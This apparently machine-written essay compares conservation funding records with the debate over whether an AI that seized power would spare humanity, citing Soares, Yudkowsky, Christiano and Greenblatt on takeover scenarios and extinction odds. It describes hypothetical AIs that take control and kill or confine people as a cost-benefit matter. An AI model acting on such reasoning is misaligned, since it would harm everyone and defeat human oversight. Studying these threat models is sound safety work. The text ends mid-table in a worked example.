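# What conservation triage reveals about how powerful agents treat weaker beings

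## The argument that a nearly indifferent AI would spare some people

Conservation triage is the practice of choosing which species to help, and which to leave without help, on a limited budget. Governments, charities and zoos do it constantly, mostly without calling it triage. A threatened species is one rated vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered on the Red List kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). There is too little money to save every threatened species, and budgets, rankings, recovery plans and court cases record the choices that result.

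Those records bear on a dispute about AI. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything that matters for getting its way, and an AI takeover follows, in which AIs acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power. Some researchers expect everyone to die. Others think that an AI that cared about humans only slightly would still keep some of them alive, because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Nobody has watched a superintelligence make this decision. The only recorded case of agents with such an advantage in power deciding which weaker beings survive is humans' long history of doing so. Both sides already cite examples from it, including horses, cows, pandas and mosquitoes, but usually for only a sentence or two.

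In conservation, a charismatic species is one that people find appealing, usually because it is large, familiar or attractive. A species' captive population is the animals that zoos and similar facilities keep and breed. A species is extinct in the wild when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or outside its native range. Reintroduction means releasing captive-bred animals into their species' former range.

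### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, gave the standard account of why an indifferent AI would kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He imagines an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans but has some other goal that more matter and energy would help it reach. Soares recalled, without rechecking the sum, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight supplies to that area in a day. Burning the biosphere would let the AI think, design and send out probes slightly sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach for good.

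Soares argues that an AI indifferent to Earth would have no reason to spare it just because space is full of resources, since it could mine both Earth and the asteroids. It would gain from consuming the biosphere if the biosphere held more energy than the AI would use to collect it. Even if the AI never touched anyone, Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun in energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). People who had just built one superintelligence could also build another that might threaten the first, and Soares thinks taking humanity apart would be easier than policing it forever.

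In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) calculated that an AI would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light if it left a hole in its collectors for Earth. He compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would never miss the money, but he has no reason to send it. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but whether he would spend it depends far more on what he wants than on his wealth.

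People might earn their share of sunlight by trading with a superintelligence. Under the law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a weaker one. Yudkowsky replies that the law assumes both workforces continue to exist. It does not show that humans could make more out of Earth's share of the sunlight than a superintelligence could make from it directly, which would be surprising. He and Soares both cite horses, whose numbers fell steeply once cars arrived. Soares suggests that cows are still around partly because nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something more useful, and he expects herds to shrink if laboratories learn to culture meat.

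But plenty of horses remain because some people like them. Soares concedes this, and agrees that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy whatever it could build from their parts. He objects that nobody knows how to make such an AI. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, which is getting an AI to want what its makers intend.

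### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly led such work at OpenAI, answered in the comments beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone rather than leaving people alive. The energy in the biosphere is negligible even on that scale. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since an AI that had to keep Earth livable could not industrialise at full speed. He estimated that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He also thought that the by-products of rapid industrialisation, which would wreck the climate, were more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere was. Guarding against human resistance would take even fewer resources. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its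 resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion.

If sparing people would take so few resources, it is not safe to assume that the AI is indifferent to their survival. Even a faint preference for human survival, or for human death, would outweigh what the AI stood to gain from the extra resources. Christiano objected that the outcome depended entirely on whether an AI would have such preferences, and that Soares had barely discussed this.

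The evidence for this argument comes mostly from humans. Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, and pointed out that people would spend far more than that on many things, such as preserving the environment, sparing strangers, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they don't believe in. In a further exchange with Soares, he said he thought humans collectively would give well over a millionth of their resources, or $100 million a year by the same estimate, to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

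Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring whether weaker beings get what they want, enough to spend a tiny share of resources on them but not enough to make a big sacrifice. Someone who likes a landscape with cows in it but doesn't care whether the cows get what they want isn't kind in this sense. Soares thought the word had too many other associations and used "pseudokindness" instead, though "slight concern" is plainer.

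Christiano argues that people kill cows to get something they want a good deal, but would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. This is his reason for using cows as an example, which might otherwise seem odd given how many of them people eat. If he is right, we would expect the powerful to kill weaker beings when they gain enough from it, but to spare them when that requires almost no sacrifice.

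The argument extends from humans to AIs on the grounds that the values of both form messily. People did not evolve specifically to care about fish or cows. The concern arose anyway, and in small doses it reduced fitness so little that natural selection barely selected against it. Christiano expects the values of AIs to form messily as well, with many moving parts, each of which could include some concern for weaker beings. For example, if a mind has *n* independent drives, and each has probability *p* of being a concern for existing weak beings, the chance that at least one is such a concern is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a thousand drives and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, that is about 63%.

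If keeping people alive takes a billionth of an AI's resources, even an AI with a hundredth of the human level of concern would easily give that much. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth, and he found it striking that anyone could be so confident of a millionfold drop from humans, the only example available.

He still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, and thought handing over control would probably be a serious, irreversible mistake even if nobody died. He worried most about war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide who ends up with everything, so sparing humans could put an AI at a serious disadvantage. He also worried about weaker AIs that kill in order to win, and about AIs whose preferences happen to conflict with human survival, such as wanting Earth in particular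 as a data centre. He thought killing out of pure indifference was possible but less likely than any of these.

### What survival would cost

Christiano offered his figures in passing. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) worked through them at more length in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He considers three causes of death: the takeover itself, if killing people helps an AI gain or keep power; industrial expansion, which kills people as a side effect; and an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Slight concern for people helps with industrial expansion but hardly at all with the other two. An AI fighting for control of the world would not risk losing to satisfy a preference worth a billionth of what it stands to gain.

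For industrial expansion he priced a few different ways of keeping people going:

- Keeping people physically alive, possibly in shelters while the oceans boil, would slow the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. That costs well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach.
- Preserving Earth as a habitable planet costs more, though probably still less than a billionth. In a later comment he put the delay at under three years and probably under one.
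- Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers, might cost about a trillionth.

The difference between uploading people and keeping their bodies alive may be smaller than this suggests. Greenblatt later pointed out that the AI has to round everyone up in either case, which accounts for most of the delay.

His probabilities, all conditional on a takeover, represent the optimistic side of the argument. He thought it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices. He then allowed for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That left about a 15% chance that industrial expansion wipes out humanity.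 Adding about 4% for deliberate extermination and 5% for the takeover itself brought the chance of extinction to around 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die anyway, so about half of everyone alive dies in expectation.

Greenblatt's 85% for a small motive rests partly on trade, meaning that aliens or other civilisations might pay the AI to keep humans alive. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guessed that trade made up about 60% of the case. It is a separate reason for survival, and conservation cannot test it. After further thought, he estimated a chance of about 35% that the AI would itself care enough about humans to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them. He had also become more pessimistic about industrial expansion, and now gave a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity or do something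 comparably bad to them.

So the number that the conservation record might move is that 35%, along with the 20% for good intentions that come to nothing.

### The argument as an inequality

The cost share, *c*, is the fraction of an agent's total resources that keeping a weaker group alive would use up. Let *w* be what the group's survival is worth to the agent, as a fraction of everything it could get. The agent spares the group when

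*w* > *c*

Suppose *w* is one in a million, Christiano's figure for humans, and keeping people alive takes one billionth of the AI's resources. The AI then values their survival at a thousand times the resources it requires. The people would still live if the resource estimate were several hundred times too low. The argument appeals to people who distrust precise forecasts about AI because it needs only rough estimates.

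If *w* is zero, the condition becomes 0 > *c*, which no positive *c* can satisfy, not even Yudkowsky's 4.5 ten-billionths for the sunlight. A bigger universe makes *c* smaller, but the condition still fails. The claim that sparing people would take few resources is about *c*, while the claim that the AI doesn't care is about *w*. Much of the quarrel over Arnault's $77 came from readers missing this distinction. Yudkowsky aimed that comparison at people who thought the size of the solar system was enough by itself. He didn't mean it to show that *w* is zero, which he argues elsewhere.

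The share an AI loses by sparing people, *c*, may not be tiny. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a loss of much more than a millionth, in which case even a human level of concern would not be enough to save people. In an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate, the one that stops to build shelters could lose a substantial fraction of everything to its rivals. Greenblatt lists both possibilities and adds a third, in which people die even though *w* exceeds *c*, because the AI never gets around to so small a task.

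*w* is the harder quantity to pin down. A commenter on Greenblatt's post observed that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents does not spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI that liked humans a little and something else a lot might take that galaxy for the other thing. A slight liking leads to a slight share of resources only with some further assumption, such as diminishing returns on everything else or a taste for variety.

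Greenblatt replied that the person with the peaches has a slight preference, whereas he meant a concern that would lead an agent to give up a billionth of whatever it owned, even after it learned how rich it was. He thinks humans have this kind of concern, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He also accepts that an AI that valued only the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to favour the humans using some of it, so its *w* would be effectively zero. Another commenter thought concern that scales with wealth was a quirk of human psychology and a poor fit for an advanced AI. Neither had much evidence. The disagreement matters because *w* might fall as an agent gets richer, and then we could infer little from the millionth that humans spend today about what a vastly wealthier agent would spend.

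### The case against even slight concern

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI would most likely not care about humans, and that any concern it did have would probably be directed at the wrong thing. They explain this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and at greater length in its online supplement.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the supplement, suggests that human concern for others arose because early humans needed to predict one another. The easiest way for evolution to achieve this was probably to have each brain use itself as a model of other brains, and as a side effect, people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI during training, can't take this shortcut, because the AI doesn't begin with a humanlike brain to reuse for modelling humans. The page describes other sources of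 human concern as equally accidental. On its account, friendship grew out of the need for allies in small tribes, when humans were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of kinship and favours, so the feeling extended to outsiders. Aliens who were better at arithmetic might have evolved to help relatives in proportion to the genes they shared, and never have developed general goodwill. Even the idea that all people count equally is said to owe something to a particular religion's belief that one God made everyone. Soares had argued earlier, in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), that niceness did certain jobs for human ancestors, and that there are many ways to do those jobs without being nice.

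*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement, answers the lottery of many drives. It grants for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, and that one of these is for free people to get what they want, to which the AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe. They still expect it to go badly. Preferences distort one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too, and "getting what they want" could mean a great many things, most of them unpleasant. This is a fair objection to the calculation above, which treated drives as independent. On the odds for each drive, Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 apiece on random things until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

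Some people hope that an AI might protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt that an AI would have any such drive, but they also consider what would happen if it did. Human conservation often loses to other goals. They set that aside because it might only reflect the limits of present technology, and richer humans could perhaps meet all their goals at once. They are more concerned that people care about some parts of nature and not others. Pandas have passionate defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog got little attention and died out. Many people would be glad to see the end of malaria mosquitoes. Humans with unlimited technology might also interfere with parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, if only to add an anaesthetic. Since the human wish to preserve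 nature is shaped by every other human value, an AI's version would be shaped by its own values, which nobody can predict, and it might regard loneliness or music as people regard such parasites.

This seems right as a description of people, but it is weaker than it may appear as an argument about extinction. Selective conservation is very bad for a species picked at random, and humans would not be a random species to an AI that they had built and trained on their own writing. Greenblatt notes that humans are highly salient in training, though he gives this as a reason an AI might develop hostile preferences about them in particular. An AI with a humanlike drive to preserve things could protect humanity like the panda, neglect it like the earwig or try to eradicate it like the mosquito, and nothing in the reply shows which it would do.

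Christiano's main answer is that humans are the only example we have of a smart mind, and they care a little about weaker beings. One could object that humans chose to ask about this trait because they happen to have it. Christiano says that objection would work for art, since humans ask whether an AI will like art only because they like it themselves. But any species building an AI would ask whether it will kill its makers, whether or not that species was kind, so the human example is evidence that is not biased by the choice of question.

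Christiano also thinks the list of accidents supports the opposite conclusion. Each cause seems to contribute something by itself, and concern would be a fluke only if it needed all of them at once. Other minds would probably develop a trait with ten separate sources in their own ways. AIs have some obvious possible sources of concern, since developers train them to imitate people who are often kind and reward them for being helpful and for seeming kind. Christiano says a machine considering the same dispute could tell an equally good story about why evolved animals would never turn out nice.

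He concedes one opposing argument. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly stupid and had little time to remove it once they grew clever, whereas AI training continues as the system gets smarter. If concern for others is a handicap in training, enough training will remove it. He doubts that such a tiny amount of concern is a handicap. He could see the chance that an AI cares a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

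A single example is weak support for that much confidence, though it is hard to see how it could justify near-certainty the other way. Oddly, the participants said little about the example itself. Christiano's figure of one millionth was a guess that wasn't based on spending records, and the pandas and the earwig were only illustrations. Yet people have kept detailed records of what they spend on weaker species, which species get the money, and what happened to the rest.

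### What conservation can test

The two cases are closer in scale than one might expect. On Christiano's arithmetic, a rescue that costs $1 million a year takes one part in a hundred million of humanity's resources. That is ten times the billionth of its resources that a superintelligence would use, but it is low enough that the inequality still yields firm predictions about what humans should do. The comparison is imperfect. People depend on nature for food and clean water and enjoy looking at it, so some conservation spending is self-interest that an AI would not share. People are also related to the animals they protect, which may make them more sympathetic. Unlike frogs, humans could also tell the more powerful agent in detail what they want.

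With those faults in mind, there are eight things to ask of the record.

- **Whom does concern reach?** A generous average is no use to a group that gets none of it, and public money for wildlife goes very unevenly to a few favourites.
- **What does a budget do to it?** Concern that looks ample in total may run out when officials have to rank one species against another by cost and chance of success.
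- **Do cheap rescues happen?** If *w* is anywhere near a millionth, a species that a modest sum could save should hardly ever die out for want of it.
- **Does protection survive a rising cost?** A law can declare a species beyond price. The test comes when somebody presents the bill.
- **Does likeness help?** If people do more for animals that resemble them, that is poor news for humans facing a mind built quite differently.
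- **Is a caring minority enough?** Christiano suggested picturing a mind as an economy of smaller agents, some fraction of them kind. Most people have never lifted a finger for most species, so a great deal depends on what a few can manage while the others look away.
- **What is life like for the survivors?** The inequality counts a captive population as a success, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would agree if they were the captives.
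- **What happens to beings that the powerful dislike?** For them *w* is negative, and then a low price is no protection, because it is the killing that has become cheap.

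## Which species receive the money

Christiano guesses that people would spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker beings in total, but each species depends on its own share, and the shares are extremely unequal. Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, compiled records of 14,566 conservation projects funded by 37 governments and non-governmental organisations between 1992 and 2016. They recorded which species each project aimed to help and how the Red List rated those species.

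Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* puts the combined budget at $1.963 billion, while the University of Hong Kong press release *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (Lee, 2025) puts it at $1.93 billion. The larger figure is probably right, since it fits the sums published for particular groups. For example, the press release reports that projects spanning several major groups received $73 million, or 3.7% of the money. Either total comes to a little under $80 million a year, about 0.3% of NASA's budget.

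### Where the money went

Vertebrates received 82.9% of the money. Plants and invertebrates each received 6.6%, or $129 million according to Plant Based News' *Conservation Funding Prioritizes Large Mammals Over More Threatened Species, Study Finds*, and fungi and algae received almost nothing. Birds and mammals received 85% of the vertebrate money and amphibians 2.8%, which is a little over 2% of the total. Amphibians are also the most threatened vertebrates. *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation* reports that 41% of amphibian species are threatened, compared with 25% of mammals, 21% of reptiles and 14% of birds.

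Funding is just as lopsided within each group. In *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation*, Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues (2025) report that 86% of mammal funding went to primates, carnivores, whales and dolphins, elephants and rhinoceroses, which make up about a third of threatened mammals, and that 92% of mammal species got nothing. Seven species of marine turtle took 87% of the reptile money. Elephants alone received $73.5 million, more than all 12,000 or so reptile species combined, so the reptiles other than marine turtles, including more than a thousand threatened lizards and snakes, shared less than $10 million over 25 years, or about $30 per species per year.

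Extinction risk explains little of how the money was divided. Species that the Red List rates "least concern", its safest category, received 29% of it. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many* reports that more than 500 projects went to animals such as grey wolves and brown bears, which are both in that category. About 94% of threatened species had no project. *The bias in saving nature* (Butler, 2025) gives the number of threatened species as just over 24,000, so roughly 1,500 had at least one project.

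Some of the spending on safe species is reasonable. Wolves can be in trouble in one country while the species thrives worldwide, and an animal may be safe today because people paid to protect it. Hughes and her co-authors are more critical of the continued grants for the Eurasian otter, which lives in more than 80 countries, and for elephants, which have filled the available habitat in many regions, to the point where managers give them contraceptives.

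Guénard's team also found no correlation between how much money a species received and whether its numbers were rising. Funders may choose species that are already in steep decline, so this doesn't show that the money was wasted. A study of 109 countries by Anthony Waldron and his collaborators found that conservation spending between 1992 and 2003 significantly reduced biodiversity loss, according to the University of Oxford.

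### What the count leaves out

The 94% probably overstates the share of threatened species that nobody helps, because the records cover only projects aimed at species and paid for by large funders. They miss many local efforts and most work on habitats. Inmaculada Álvarez-Manzaneda, an ecologist at the University of Granada, raised this limitation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025), noting that a species' survival often depends directly on protecting the place where it lives.

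The 6% figure may cover only projects that dealt with a single species. Hughes and colleagues link it to about 8,400 projects, which is close to the number of single-species projects (57% of 14,566, or about 8,300). If so, a frog that benefited from a project for all the frogs of Madagascar would count as unsupported.

Senior, Bagwyn and colleagues looked for any recorded help, rather than money, in *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* (2024). They took 5,963 threatened land species from groups that the Red List has assessed comprehensively, and searched the Red List and four other databases for protected habitat, trade controls, control of invasive species, reintroductions, international legislation and education programmes. They found no adequate help for 58% of the species. They counted habitat as adequately protected only if protected areas covered enough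 of a species' range to meet a target set for that species. If any overlap with a protected area counts, the share without help falls to 19%.

The researchers could not tell whether the remaining species were neglected or whether people had helped them without recording it in the databases. Species can also go without help for reasons other than indifference. In 74% of the cases where a species needed protection from an invader and lacked it, the invader was chytrid, a fungus that infects amphibians and has no effective treatment yet.

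So the share of threatened land species that get no help at all could be closer to 20% than 95%. But most of the difference between 58% and 19% comes from species whose range happens to overlap a park. Of the species threatened by habitat loss, 75% live in at least one protected area, but only 9% have enough protected habitat. Similarly, an AI that preserved parts of the Earth for its own reasons might leave some humans alive without caring about them, and it would have no reason to check that they had enough to live on.

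In another respect, the 94% figure understates the neglect. The IUCN has assessed 80% of vertebrate species but only 1.8% of invertebrates, and a species that has not been assessed cannot be listed as threatened, however few remain. The list of threatened species has also nearly doubled since the period Guénard's team studied, from 24,422 in 2018 to 46,418 in 2025.

### Why some species do better

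The US government has kept unusually detailed accounts of what it spends on each species. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman used a regression to estimate how strongly this spending was related to a species' body size, its taxonomic group and how much danger it was in, holding the other factors fixed each time. Size and group explained more of the spending than danger did, and species in greater danger, if anything, received less.

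The Fish and Wildlife Service gives each protected species an official priority rank that could guide spending. In *Does animal charisma influence conservation funding for vertebrate species under the US Endangered Species Act?*, Bellon (2019) found that spending on vertebrates was more closely related to each animal's popularity online than to its rank.

Higher spending on big animals may not show greater concern for them, because they usually need more land and cost more to protect. A bear may get a thousand times as much money as a snail because it needs a thousand times as much. That can explain why a snail gets less, but it makes it harder to explain why a snail gets nothing. If people spare whatever costs little to spare, small animals should be among the first to get money.

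About half of the roughly $1.2 billion spent on protected species in 2020 went to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast, according to an Associated Press analysis of federal figures. The Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100, and more than 200 other protected species received nothing.

Much of the spending on salmon, the biggest item in the American accounts, reflects law and human interests. People eat salmon, tribes have treaty rights to fish for them, and the fish need to get past large dams, so agencies with legal duties towards them face enormous bills. Charm doesn't explain the whole pattern of spending, since salmon are not especially charming animals.

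Evidence from Europe also suggests that charm doesn't fully explain which species receive money. Correia, Brommer and colleagues (2024), in *Conservation needs and opportunities drive LIFE funding allocation for European birds*, examined LIFE, the European Union's fund for environmental projects. They studied 548 bird species, including 315 that LIFE had never funded, because earlier studies that looked only at funded species could misjudge why those species were chosen. A bird was more likely to receive money if EU law singled it out for protection, if its European population was a conservation concern, and if scientists had studied it well. How attractive people found it in photographs made no difference. Popular birds were less likely to receive any money, but those that did got more projects.

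This is decent evidence that a funder with clear rules can resist its own tastes, at least when choosing among birds. But in *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues (2020) found that LIFE had invested about €970 million in vertebrates and €150 million in invertebrates. Europe has around 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so LIFE invested 468 times as much per vertebrate species as per invertebrate species.

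Nearly all of that gap comes from which species received any money. LIFE funded 23% of the vertebrates and 0.06% of the invertebrates. The 78 funded invertebrates received an average of €1.9 million each, not far below the €2.4 million for funded vertebrates.

*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) explains why species that already get attention tend to get more. Campaigners find it easier to raise money for an animal the public already knows. Scientists prefer to collect data on large, appealing species, so those species have the evidence that a good grant application needs. Alice Hughes told Lee that she had lost count of the collaborators who had switched to other organisms because theirs were hard to fund. Freshwater snails account for 30% of recently documented extinctions, and they have some of the most out-of-date assessments.

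Caldwell, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) found in *Global trends and biases in biodiversity conservation research* that the biases in conservation research had not changed over time and that researchers were increasingly concentrating on the same species. Even among turtles, a fairly popular group, *Which turtle should I study?* finds that scientists have published no more on threatened species than on safe ones.

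A few funders try to be impartial. In its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the Mohamed bin Zayed Species Conservation Fund says the lichen is as important as the lion and promises to judge each project only by what it would do for the species. The fund had put $42.5 million into 3,180 projects by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). That is about $13,000 a project, and the total is well short of what elephants got in Guénard's data.

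### Is it a millionth?

Spending records allow a rough check on Christiano's guess. The projects in Guénard's data cost about $79 million a year, and world output averaged roughly $50 trillion a year over the same period:

$79 million ÷ $50 trillion ≈ 1.6 millionths

Humans narrowly pass, though they would narrowly fail against Christiano's own figure of $100 million a year. But the numerator leaves out far too much spending to settle whether they pass. In 2020, the American government alone reported spending about 15 times as much on protected species as the yearly average for all the projects in the study.

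Broader estimates of conservation spending vary widely. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* cites an estimate by Waldron and colleagues that major conservation programmes cost $21.5 billion a year by the late 2000s. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report from the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University, estimated all spending on biodiversity in 2019 at $124 billion to $143 billion.

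| What the estimate covers | Spending per year | World output per year | Share, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species projects, 1992 to 2016 | $79 million | about $50 trillion | 1.6 |
| Major conservation programmes, late 2000s | $21.5 billion | about $60 trillion | about 360 |
| All biodiversity spending, 2019 | $124–143 billion | about $87 trillion | about 1,400–1,600 |

The last share is nearly a thousand times the first, mostly because the two estimates cover different kinds of spending. The first includes only projects for named species or groups, from a limited set of funders. The last also includes national parks, payments to farmers, and the protection of forests and wetlands that supply cities with water. A city that protects a wetland to keep its water clean may also save many frogs, but it would probably spend the same amount if none lived there.

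Even the largest estimate of spending may understate what people give up for other species. When a government keeps loggers out of a forest, the main sacrifice may be the uncut timber, which doesn't appear in any conservation budget.

None of this measures kindness as Christiano defined it, which is caring whether weaker beings get what they want. Conservationists mostly aim to keep a species going, and sometimes that means acting against individual animals. They poison rats to save island birds, and the cost of the poison counts as conservation spending. They also give some elephants contraceptives, which the elephants presumably did not choose.

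People can also value a species highly in a way that harms it. Ladle and his co-authors describe a trap in which collectors pay more for an animal as it becomes rarer, which encourages hunters to take the last ones. The Chinese bahaba, a fish prized in traditional medicine, is now too scarce for anyone to make a living from it, but crews looking for other fish still take the few they find.

A weaker form of Christiano's claim holds. Humans clearly spend more than a millionth of their resources on preserving other species, but they do so for a mixture of reasons, and it's hard to say how much is for the animals' sake. There may also be enough money to protect many more species. Butler reports the study's estimate that reducing extinction risks would cost roughly $4 billion a year, about 3% of the 2019 total. Governments could not simply redirect existing spending, since much of it already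 pays for parks that threatened species need. Still, the neglect of so many species is hard to explain by a lack of money.

### Whether the favourites shelter the rest

Conservation charities answer the charge of favouritism by saying that they choose an elephant or a tiger as a flagship, a popular species that raises money for conservation more widely. A reserve big enough for tigers also has room for other species. On this view, it's misleading to break down spending by species, because money spent on tigers also pays for the habitat of less popular animals, such as beetles.

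This is partly true, and the study would tend to miss it because it focuses on species projects. Money for elephants also may not come at the expense of frogs. A donor who gives because of an elephant on a poster might otherwise have given to a hospital or bought a coat.

Flagship species often don't live where other species need protection. José Prenda, a zoologist at the University of Huelva, told Science Media Centre Spain that the species people like are poor guides to where other species are abundant, so helping popular species doesn't help those in more danger. A tiger reserve, for example, doesn't protect a snail that lives only in one spring in another country. Prenda named molluscs, amphibians, fungi and freshwater fish as the groups suffering most. Hughes's team adds that caves, the deep sea and other habitats without charismatic animals will continue to be overlooked.

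If an AI cared about something other than people, this would help people only to the extent that the thing needed the same conditions they do. For example, an AI that wanted to preserve the rainforest might keep some of Earth's climate intact. Preserving human writing wouldn't require that, because copies on a disk don't need air.

### What an average can hide

The inequality applies to each group separately, whereas Christiano's millionth is the total people would give to all weaker beings. That total can be respectable even if *w* is zero for most of them. Split equally among 24,000 threatened species, the $79 million would come to about $3,300 a year each. But 47 species received nearly 40% of the single-species money, and the typical threatened species got nothing. An AI could likewise pass the one-millionth test by helping a few kinds of weaker beings and leaving most to die.

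Part of this bias toward popular species may be peculiar to humans. Thousands of donors and dozens of agencies choose separately, often without knowing what the others have funded, so they can all end up funding elephants. A single AI with one budget might see that elephants already had enough money and fund frogs instead. The American case makes this less reassuring, because a single government had its own priority list and a species' popularity still affected funding more than its place on the list.

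Humans would also have some advantages over the frogs. They are one species, so an AI with a little concern for weak agents would have far fewer kinds to divide it among. They would also be familiar to an AI trained on their writing. Ladle and other researchers found that the birds most prominent online were conspicuous species that live near technologically advanced societies and interact directly with people. If attention works in an AI as it does in people, humans have a good chance of being favored as elephants are.

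But an AI need not treat all humans alike. Guénard's data show that funders favour mammals over amphibians and marine turtles over other reptiles, and the inequality doesn't rule out similar favouritism within a species. The argument implies only that some people would live. An AI could spend its whole millionth on a few thousand people it found interesting, much as funders spent most of the reptile money on seven turtle species.

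## How New Zealand and New South Wales rank species

Few agencies that divide up conservation money have written down a rule for doing it, which leaves plenty of room to favor popular animals. New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales did write one down. They scored threatened species by how much good each dollar would do, then ranked them. Their lists help to show whether a species goes without help because people don't care about it or because they care but have run out of money, which would be much less likely to happen to a superintelligence.

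### Weitzman's ark

In *The Noah's Ark Problem*, Weitzman (1998) worked out how someone with a limited budget should choose which species to save. Noah knows a flood is coming and has an ark of fixed size, which stands for the budget. Boarding a species stands for any project that raises its chance of survival, such as protecting its habitat. Weitzman compares each species to a library whose books are its genes. Related species hold some of the same books, and Noah wants as many different books as possible to survive, along with the species he likes or finds useful.

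Weitzman's rule gives each species a score:

*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

- *R* is the species' priority. Noah boards the species with the highest *R* first and works down the list until the ark is full.
- *D* is its distinctiveness, meaning how much it carries that no relative also carries.
- *U* is its direct value to people, apart from what it adds to diversity. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), a tribute on an economics blog, gives the examples of cute pandas and useful goats.
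- Δ*P* is how much the project would raise the species' probability of survival.
- *C* is what the project costs.

Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014) explain in *Conservation priorities when species interact* that the list is an approximation. Weitzman replaced Noah's true objective with a linear approximation, which turns a hard problem into one that a ranking can solve.

In the exact solution, Noah gives some species full protection and others the bare minimum, with at most one in between. He doesn't necessarily favour the most endangered species. Suppose one of two related species has a 99% chance of surviving and the other has a 1% chance, and the same money would raise either chance by one percentage point. Weitzman would spend it on the safe one. The books that both libraries hold disappear only if both species die out, so helping the safe species protects those books in the 99%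 of cases where its relative dies out, while helping the endangered species protects them only in the 1% of cases where the safe one does. The money therefore does 99 times as much to protect the shared books when it goes to the safe species.

Courtois and his co-authors object that the score treats species as if they didn't depend on one another, so it suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a forest. If a predator depends on its prey, saving the prey may be the cheapest way to keep both. They replace *D* + *U* with the total value of all the species a project would affect. In New Zealand, for example, native bats are the only remaining pollinators of the wood rose, as Rawlence and Monks (2024) point out in *NZ's endangered plants and animals are worth saving, whatever the cost*, so money spent on the bats also helps keep the wood rose alive.

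Noah has to choose only because the ark is too small. Weitzman remarks that with unlimited resources, he might save every species.

### The formula that governments adopted

Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Hugh Possingham published a similar formula in 2009, designed for New Zealand's threatened species:

priority = *W* × *B* × *S* / *C*

*W* is the weight, or how much the agency values this species compared with others. *B* is the benefit, or how much the species' chance of survival rises if the project works. *S* is the chance that the project works, and *C* is the project's cost. *W* corresponds to Weitzman's *D* + *U*, and *B* × *S* to his Δ*P*.

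In an invented example, an agency has $8 million and four species to consider, and it gives each a weight of 1. Species B is a popular animal. The expected gain, *B* × *S*, is the number of extra species that a project would save on average.

| Species | Benefit | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | $1 million | 0.72 | 0.72 |
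| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | $0.5 million | 0.30 | 0.60 |
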